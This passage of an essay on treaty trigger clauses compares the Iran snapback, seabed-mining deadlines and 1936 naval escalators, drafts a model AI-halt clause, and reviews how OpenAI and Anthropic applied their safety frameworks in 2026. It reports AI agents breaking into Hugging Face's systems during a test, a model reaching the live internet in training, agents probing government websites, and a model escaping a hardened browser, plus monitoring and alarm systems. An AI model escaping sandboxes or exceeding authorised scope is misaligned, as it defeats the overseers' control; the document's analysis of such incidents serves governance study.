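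- Russia maintains that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and that the older ones had already lost their force in 2015, according to a United Nations transcript. The three governments answer that the snapback, once complete, cancelled the expiry date.
- An earlier quarrel was over who could pull the trigger. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years before, claimed that the resolution still gave it "a fixed right to initiate snapback", in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020). Most of the Council did not accept this.

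The expiry date also shaped the timing. Because the process took 30 days, the three governments could safely start it no later than about 18 September. In July they had offered to extend the deadline to leave more time for talks, on conditions that Iran did not accept. When a trigger is about to lapse, its holders have a reason to use it while they still can, even if waiting might be better for everyone.

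Russia and China regained a veto after the UN sanctions on Iran were restored. A Security Council committee has to oversee the sanctions, with a panel of experts to investigate breaches. The committee adopts its reports by consensus, so Russia and China can block them (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)). The dispute over the committee also held up the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. In March 2026, when the United States was already at war with Iran, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from even discussing the committee and lost by 11 votes to 2 (Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026)). In September 2026, nearly a year after the snapback, the committee still had no chair and nobody had reconstituted the expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate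 UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). American officials also accuse Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in breach of the restored sanctions, VOA reported.

The clause worked as its drafters designed it to, on the day they specified. Western governments treat the sanctions as legally binding, but two permanent members of the Council do not. A voting rule can bring a duty into force over the objections of powerful states without getting them to carry it out.

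### The deadline for seabed mining rules

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its member states expected to need detailed rules before anyone mined there, and to argue over them. A 1994 agreement therefore let any state with a company that intended to apply to mine start a two-year deadline for the Authority's Council to finish the rules. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to consider applications anyway, under whatever regulations existed at the time.

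Nauru, a Pacific island nation of about 8,000 people that sponsored a mining company, invoked the two-year clause in June 2021, with effect from 9 July. Two years later the rules were unfinished. On 21 July 2023 the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) decided that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules and said it intended to adopt them during its thirtieth session, which fell in 2025. If an application arrived first, the Council would begin by discussing what the clause meant. In a second decision the same day, it asked to be told of any application within three business days.

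The deadline was meant to force a compromise, with states that disliked mining accepting imperfect rules to avoid mining with none. But it was unclear what would happen if the deadline was missed. Supporters of mining could read the clause as obliging the Council to approve an application, while opponents could read it as leaving the Council free to refuse. Each side could hope to benefit from a missed deadline, so neither had to compromise. The rules also needed consensus in the 36-member Council, so any one member could cause the deadline to be missed.

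No application had arrived by the deadline, so the fallback remained untested. The thirtieth session also ended, in July 2025, with the rules unfinished. By then, the parent of the company that Nauru had sponsored had already applied elsewhere. In April 2025 its American subsidiary asked the United States government for a permit under a 1980 domestic law. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which established the Authority, so this applicant no longer needed the disputed clause.

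### The escalator clauses of 1936

The London Naval Treaty of March 1936 had triggers that released its parties from a duty. Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons or with guns wider than 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference and Italy did not sign. The three governments wanted limits but did not want to face a Japanese ship that exceeded them.

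The negotiators used an automatic rule for guns. If any state that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would become 16 inches. Japan refused in late March, so the limit rose without a meeting or a vote. The United States redesigned its two new battleships to carry 16-inch guns. Britain was also free to use larger guns, but it kept 14-inch guns on its new ships because redesigning them would have caused delay when it feared war was near.

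The tonnage limit worked differently. If a party thought a country outside the treaty was exceeding the limit, it could do so too, as far as its security required. It first had to tell the other parties how far it meant to exceed the limit, then consult them for three months. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building anything above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to answer, which they took as sufficient reason to act. They gave notice on 31 March and signed a protocol on 30 June raising the limit to 45,000 tons.

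Britain, France and the United States were right to suspect Japan. It had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, almost eight months before the protocol was signed. The ship had 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, far above even the new limit. The clauses still worked as written, and the consultation kept three governments with strong reasons to abandon the treaty within a common limit for a little longer.

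### Why some triggers delivered and others did not

| Trigger | Who could stop it | Who would pay | Was the duty written in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficits, 2003 | Just over a third of the weighted votes | France and Germany, two of the largest members | Partly: the Council still had to choose the sanctions | None |
| EU deficits, 2016 | A qualified majority, or the Commission and Council together through a waiver | Spain and Portugal, 0.2% of GDP | Yes, to the euro | Fines cancelled |
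| Iran sanctions, 2025 | Nobody, unless nine members and all five permanent ones allowed it | Iran, and firms that traded with it | Yes, in six old resolutions | Sanctions restored on time, but not by Russia or China |
| Seabed rules, 2023 | Any member of the Council | States on whichever side gave way | No | Deadline missed |
| Naval guns, 1937 | Nobody | Nobody inside the treaty was obliged to pay | Yes | Limit raised at once |
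| Naval tonnage, 1938 | Nobody, after three months | Nobody inside the treaty was obliged to pay | Partly: each party chose how far to depart | Limit raised |

Six events under four agreements are too few to separate these causes properly, and some of the causes occur together. Still, the table rules out a few simple explanations.

The size of the cost can't explain every outcome. A fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP is small for a state, as the Council pointed out to Portugal, and it still went unpaid. Writing the duty in advance was not enough either, since the fine was specified exactly. But the one trigger with no duty written in advance led only to more meetings, so writing it in advance looks necessary, or close to it, for anything that has to start quickly.

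Veto power explains more. The process stopped wherever the state that had to bear the burden, or its friends, could block it by withholding votes or lobbying whoever held the waiver. They could not do so in the Iranian case or either naval case.

In the column on who pays, the triggers that worked either imposed a burden on a state that had no part in the negotiations or freed the parties from one they already wanted to drop. Governments using a trigger in either way have no time inconsistency to overcome. In none of these cases did a powerful state accept a large burden because a clause it had signed years earlier required it to. The Montreal Protocol's default cut might have become the exception, but the parties replaced it with a stricter limit before it was due.

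A halt on AI development would combine the worst entries in the table. The burden would be large, it would fall on the United States or China, and each would have a great deal of influence over any vote. Drafters can't do much about the size of the burden or who bears it, but they can remove the veto and write the duty in full, so that a government that refuses has to do so openly. Whether that is enough depends on the penalties it would then face.

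### A model activation clause

The clause below assumes a treaty with two annexes that the parties have already adopted. Annex A describes the tests and the result that counts as crossing the threshold. Annex B describes the halt and the safeguards that would end it. The treaty also has a lower, early threshold that triggers only closer testing. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1\. The Panel shall decide by majority, within 60 days of receiving the test results, whether a model meets the condition in Annex A. If it has not decided by then, or if a Party has refused the tests, the Parties shall treat the condition as met until the Panel decides otherwise.

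The European court could do nothing about failed votes, so the clause gives legal effect to the absence of a decision. It also settles what follows an inconclusive test, which Scholefield and colleagues left open. The naval powers likewise gave legal effect to Japan's silence. The drawback is more false alarms, and an understaffed panel could cause one by being slow.

> 2\. Annex B shall apply to every Party from the thirtieth day after the condition is met, without any further decision.

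Thirty days was enough for the snapback, but it is realistic here only if parties pass the necessary laws when they ratify. Annex B also has to be complete from the beginning. Otherwise the parties will face a deadline without rules, like the Seabed Authority.

> 3\. The Parties may postpone Annex B only by a decision taken within those thirty days. The decision needs the support of two-thirds of the Parties that have a model above the early threshold, and of two-thirds of the other Parties.

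Excluding only the state concerned from the vote would let the two leaders vote for each other, as France and Germany could. Excluding both would leave the decision to states that give up nothing, and the leaders would probably not sign. With two groups, neither leader can escape with the votes of small states alone, because the other leader can refuse. If both leaders want to escape, the remaining states can still hold them to the halt. Washington and Beijing may each accept this mainly because it binds the other.

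> 4\. No other body may waive, reduce or suspend Annex B.

This sentence is included because of Spain and Portugal. Negotiators will ask for an exception, and if they must have one, it should cover only a closed list of facts that the Panel can check, such as an error in the test. A "reasoned request" should not be enough.

> 5\. A Party that disputes the finding or the procedure may apply to the Tribunal, which shall rule within 90 days. Annex B applies in the meantime.

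Nobody had the authority to settle whether the snapback was valid, so both versions of the law persist. A tribunal can't force a great power to comply, but it can settle whether that power is in breach, which matters to every other state deciding how to respond.

> 6\. The Panel and the inspectors shall take office when this treaty enters into force. They shall remain in office until their successors replace them, and shall report to all Parties without prior approval.

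This paragraph is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to the Iran committee, which lost its chair, its experts and its reports because of the same dispute. A party could still refuse to appoint successors, but the existing members would then stay in place.

> 7\. Annex B shall cease to apply when the Panel finds that the safeguards it describes are in place. The expiry of this treaty, or of any part of it, does not end a halt that has begun.

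The second sentence answers Russia's argument about October 2025. Drafters should also avoid putting an expiry date on the trigger itself, since a deadline would tempt its holders to use it early.

> 8\. If the Panel finds that a State outside this treaty has a model that meets the condition in Annex A, a Party may depart from Annex B. That Party shall first notify the other Parties of how far it intends to depart, and consult them for 60 days.

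This is the escalator clause from the naval treaties, and a leading state would probably insist on something like it. The presumption in paragraph 1 doesn't extend to outsiders. If it did, any party tired of the halt could leave on suspicion alone, because an outsider will always refuse the tests. The drawback is that suspicion can be justified, as it was in 1938, when Japan was building the *Yamato*, and a Panel that waits for proof may act only after an outsider's project is well under way.

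## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were reached

Governments have never had to apply a clause like this to an AI model, but AI companies have had to apply their own rules. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, the safeguards each one requires, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready. In 2026 OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the highest level in its framework. Anthropic rewrote its framework while it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds.

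### What the companies promised

These frameworks are if-then commitments, and the costly part is the promise to delay a model until its safeguards exist. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky proposed leaving a margin by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a model is close to the capability.

The earliest frameworks made different commitments about delay. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed to pause if it could not meet the standard for the next level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ranked risks from low to critical. With safeguards taken into account, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below.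 Google DeepMind promised less. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop work "or implement additional protocols", which gave it a way to continue.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce similar frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025. Each company would choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Karnofsky hoped this would let companies test rules that regulators might later enforce.

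### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, including its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and another set was not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy. The lapses were small, but the company dealt with the late tests by extending the interval to six months.

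Anthropic faced a more serious difficulty with its threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

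Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April the company clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy did not require it.

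In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. It now issues Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has released. The company's trustees can request an outside review of those reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

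Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more open to scrutiny. The concern about competitors is clearest in what Amodei wrote nine months later. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

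This is a serious argument. If rivals carry on, and a lone halt costs 100, as in the signing calculation, but avoids only 40 of harm, it is not worth making even when the danger is certain. But Anthropic's critics could point out that rivals existed in 2023 too. If the pledge had always depended on what rivals did, the company could have said so in the first version, and readers would have known how much to rely on it. If the companies are as close as Amodei says, a rule that applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead will seldom require a pause.

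Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before declaring the threshold crossed, so it did not break the pledge. The timing still fits the time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's model. Amodei has said that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once candidates mentioned it. If the pledge was one of those practices, Anthropic had already gained much of its benefit by the time it looked likely to become expensive.

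### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the low and medium levels and keeps High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

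Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

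One critic objected at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that even the standard for the High level was "super vague" and did not indicate how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI had not written a standard for the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A different model, Astra, then did unusually well in OpenAI's internal tests. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical abilities. The company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

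OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that Astra had reached the level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

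In the same post, OpenAI said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. AFP reported that the company began rolling out the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions first, and a programme for defenders was due to follow. The safeguards could also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

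OpenAI later took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. The model was also rated Critical, which by then limited who could use a model but didn't prevent its release. OpenAI released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company said the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

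### The written rule and what OpenAI did

| The 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | On 18 August it was still planning the update, and its post of 1 September linked to the April 2025 version |
| Halt development of a Critical model until a Critical standard exists | It paused some Astra work on 7 August, continued the rest under stricter controls, and described its safeguards when it declared the level reached |
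| Put extra safeguards in place during development, even for a model only forecast to reach Critical | It tightened isolation, network access and monitoring from 7 August |
| Release only when safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | It judged that they did, and restricted the strongest functions |

OpenAI met the last two requirements by its own assessment, but clearly missed the first. Whether it met the halt requirement depends on how one reads the framework. In OpenAI's favour, the rule applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September the company had said only that it could not rule this out. It then announced that the model had reached that level and described its safeguards in the same announcement, so a halt between the two would have lasted no time.

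A company that controls when it announces a finding could always keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category until it finishes the safeguards, and continue development meanwhile. OpenAI did use the 25 days to strengthen its protections, which was the rule's purpose, but the framework let the company decide how much work to stop.

It is also doubtful whether a list of safeguards counts as a standard. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but without a pass mark nobody outside can tell whether it is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the model's own refusals at least once with a probability of

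1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI backs up the refusals with other defences, such as account monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, so the real risk is probably much lower. A written standard would have stated how low all the defences together had to bring the risk.

### Which pauses came from a threshold

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the company's summer pauses to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. The table separates the causes as far as the public record allows.

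| When, in 2026 | What stopped | What set it off | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
| From 7 August | Astra work that missed the new security controls | The finding that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Written threshold, suspected but not declared |
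| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The break-in, with Astra's possible level as a further reason | Mainly incident |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two events | Mixed |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed break-ins during the company's own tests | Incident |
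| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the live internet | Incident |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep within its authorised scope | Failed test |
| November to January | The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model | The company's wish for better security and alignment | Company's choice |

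No written threshold caused either company to halt all development of a model. The closest case was the partial pause of 7 August, but OpenAI was already tightening security because of the break-in and might have stopped much of the same work anyway. The threshold's effect is clearer in the monitoring rules. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. After it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

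Incidents probably had more effect because they were harder to dispute. A company has to interpret test results before it can say that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI wrote in 2025, under the High level of its framework, that a model able to escape its sandbox or evade monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But it reorganised its research systems only after agents had escaped.

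Some of the rules OpenAI wrote afterwards resemble a well-designed activation clause, with a specific trigger, people on duty to respond, and a pause when there is doubt. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model exploited a misconfigured network service during training and reached the internet. The system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, it raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems.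 The replay is weaker evidence than the September alarm, because the engineers had designed the system with the July incident in mind.

The September pause that followed was much broader than the affected training run. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, but in both accounts something had already gone wrong when OpenAI paused.

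GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI had not published the score that a model needed to pass. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release after internal tests. The decision resembles an if-then rule that worked, because OpenAI had listed keeping within authorised scope among the safeguards that justified releasing the first Astra, and it withheld the new model when that safeguard was missing. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, says only that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has since made a safety review a condition for moving a model from research to internal use and from there to release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access.

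Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, but the company had clarified in April that it was free to delay anyway. It also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one.

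*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either measure. The company is the only source for the original date, and it decides when its security is good enough. It also decides which research counts as capabilities work, which the 14-day wait covers, and which counts as safety work, which is exempt. The post accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had disclosed a delay to investors before its stock market listing, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

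### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted this change with the company's earlier promise to release nothing above medium risk.

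These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, and the company did not rely on the clause when it released Astra. But the conditions could still let the least careful company set the standard for the others. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8 on an invented ten-point scale, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. If the three all had this clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 3. Each might honestly judge that its own reduction added little to the danger, given what the fourth had already released, but together the three reductions would leave almost no careful developer in the market.

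The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty worked on the same principle, but a government had to consult the other parties first. OpenAI consults nobody, and no outside body has to confirm that the rival's safeguards are worse, although a company losing customers to the rival is a poor judge of that.

By late 2026 both companies were asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, one of which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. The proposals would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model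 Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even the good example Anthropic tries to set is "woefully inadequate", and that it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the standard itself is too low, so a law requiring every company to follow Anthropic's practice would not address his criticism.

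OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders want shared standards that require a company to prove it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the company would have to prove that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

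OpenAI suggests measuring capability by starting from perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check, so perplexity would be a weak basis for a treaty.

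OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of a costly choice made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The complaint is reasonable, and that knowledge is the main thing a treaty with inspectors could provide.

### What changes when states make the promise

Companies can rewrite their promises without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last year of that period. Many of the changes were sensible, since the first version contained placeholder tests and unclear definitions. But the same freedom let it correct a definition in one version and remove a duty in another. Under a treaty, a party would need the agreement of others to remove a duty, including some of the states that the duty protects. Correcting a bad definition could then take years, so a treaty needs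 a quick procedure that allows technical corrections but not changes to the duties themselves.

States can also separate the developer from the judge more easily than companies can. At OpenAI, staff recommend, leaders decide and the board oversees, all within one organisation. A panel of the treaty's parties could make its finding on the day the evidence supported it, whether or not the safeguards were ready. But the panel would probably be slower than a company. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after reaching it and paused some of the work immediately, whereas the model clause above allows 60 days for a finding and 30 more before the halt. A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring governments to impose monitoring and secure testing, while the panel considers the halt, as soon as a developer or tester says it cannot rule out that the threshold has been reached.

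Courts can enforce some company commitments more readily than treaties. GovAI notes that company frameworks have become a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the European Union's AI Act, much as Karnofsky hoped. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that applies parts of its safety practices to the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as going beyond current law. A regulator can take a company to court for breaking a promise that a law covers, but the company can still change its mind about a promise that appears only in its own framework, such as the halt at the Critical level.

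A treaty can't give one great power that kind of authority over another, but it can require each party to put the halt into domestic law when it ratifies. A company that refused to stop would then face its own country's courts, even if no international court could force its government to act. This would work only as long as the government wanted it to, since the legislature could repeal the law.

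## Keeping parties to a duty when it falls due

Even if domestic law requires a halt, whether it happens still depends on what the leading state's government wants when the duty begins. The main objection to a conditional treaty is that it lets every state race to the threshold and then relies on all of them to stop there, when the leader has the most to gain by going on.

By the time the duty falls due, the leading country's companies will have built their data centres and raised money against expected profits. They will also be close to the dangerous capability, so a secret project could finish quickly, leaving other governments little time to notice it. A cheat would have had much further to go if the parties had stopped two years earlier. Rivals can foresee this, so they will keep their own projects ready to restart, which gives the leading country a reason to distrust them.

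But waiting also makes a halt more attractive, because the danger is no longer hypothetical. The state in the signing calculation refused to halt while it put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the state would lose 100 from a joint halt but avoid harm worth 150, leaving it 50 better off. Whether it stops depends on how much more it could get by cheating.

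### A condition for compliance

Let V be the value to a state of a joint halt, T its gain from breaking the treaty while the others stop, q the chance that they catch it in time, and L the loss they then impose. The state complies if

V ≥ T − qL.

With V = 50, T = 120 and L = 100, q must be at least 0.7. If a growing lead raises T to 180, L must be at least 130 even if detection is certain.

| Gain from breaking the treaty (T) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of being caught that keeps the state in line |
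|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 70% |
| 120 | 200 | 35% |
| 180 | 100 | None is enough |
| 180 | 130 | 100% |
| 180 | 200 | 65% |

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, use a similar rule. A penalty has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it, whatever the harm to the victims, so retaliation in kind may be too weak.

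The formula assumes that everyone else complies. Suppose a state gives this a probability r, and would lose 100 and avoid no harm if it halted alone. Halting is then worth 150r − 100. At r = 90 per cent, its value falls from 50 to 35, and q must be at least 0.85 if T and L stay the same. At 80 per cent, detection must be certain. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, thinks Washington and Beijing can have that confidence without trusting each other if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences.

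T is also smaller if cheating endangers the cheater. A leader that expects to gain 180 by continuing, but sees a one-in-four chance of losing control of its AI and losing 240 as a result, has an expected gain of only 120. Wagman would base an agreement on both governments' interest in avoiding AI that evades oversight or copies itself without permission. However, the people closest to a leading project may be the most confident that they can control it.

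Compliance also depends on how much a government values the future. If a halt brings 5 a year and a government values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, V is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. For a government that expects to leave office soon and values each year at 70 per cent of the year before, V is only about 17. With T = 120 and L = 100, that government would break the treaty even if it were certain to be caught.

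The formula also treats L as fixed, but a state that wins a race to very powerful AI may become too strong for anyone to punish. It treats the state as a single actor too, though a president may want to comply while a company or a defence ministry carries on.

### Whether treaties need penalties

Many scholars would say that the condition gives penalties too much importance. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, along with Oran Young and the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, argued that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement. They usually attributed failures to an ambiguous text, a shortage of money or officials, or social and economic changes the government could not control. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about what each party is doing. Punishment can set off prolonged retaliation, and it often hurts states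 that have complied.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but suspect that states mostly sign treaties they find easy to keep. They offer the analogy of a school board member who notices that orchestras make few mistakes even after their district has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned.

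A treaty can be called deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Cuts of more than about 37 per cent fail even if the retaliation is permanent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

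Arms control at the end of the Cold War is hard to reconcile with the theory that deep treaties need enforcement. One treaty eliminated the intermediate-range missiles in Europe, another cut conventional forces there, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut warheads by about 40 per cent. None provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that nobody can tell how deep these treaties were, because the Soviet government that would have kept the weapons no longer existed. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders could explain any deep treaty without penalties by saying that the members had changed their minds.

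States may also punish violations when the treaty doesn't provide for punishment. Koremenos (2014) asks why the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no punishment provisions while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set them out in detail. She argues that states sometimes leave such provisions out on purpose and punish informally. If so, both sides of the debate may have undercounted enforcement.

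*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) describes how the view that law and institutions matter revived after decades of neglect. A drafter can use that view for small or accidental breaches of an AI treaty, such as late reports and disputed test scores, which call for help and a quick ruling. But the halt itself would require the leader to depart very far from its own plans. START offers little reassurance here, because the Soviet Union had largely lost interest in the arms race by then, and there is no sign that the United States or China has lost interest in the AI race.

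### Verification before the threshold

States that violated the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, had little to fear from detection or punishment. In the 1920s and 1930s the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, adds that domestic politics kept American officials from responding effectively to the violations they knew about or suspected. American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limits.

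Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They argue that governments could agree to build it even if they can't yet agree on whether to halt, and that it would also help against terrorism. If a treaty deferred the duty to halt, with the Off Switch in place inspectors would already know where the chips are when that duty began.

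Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would find the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity-use data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors. The United States and China could also each run their own checks on the other.

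Chip production is concentrated enough to make verification plausible. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. It recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can confirm or contradict their employers' claims, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that can report their location and limit how many of them a user can link together. Manufacturers must build in these features before selling the chips, which is another reason to start early.

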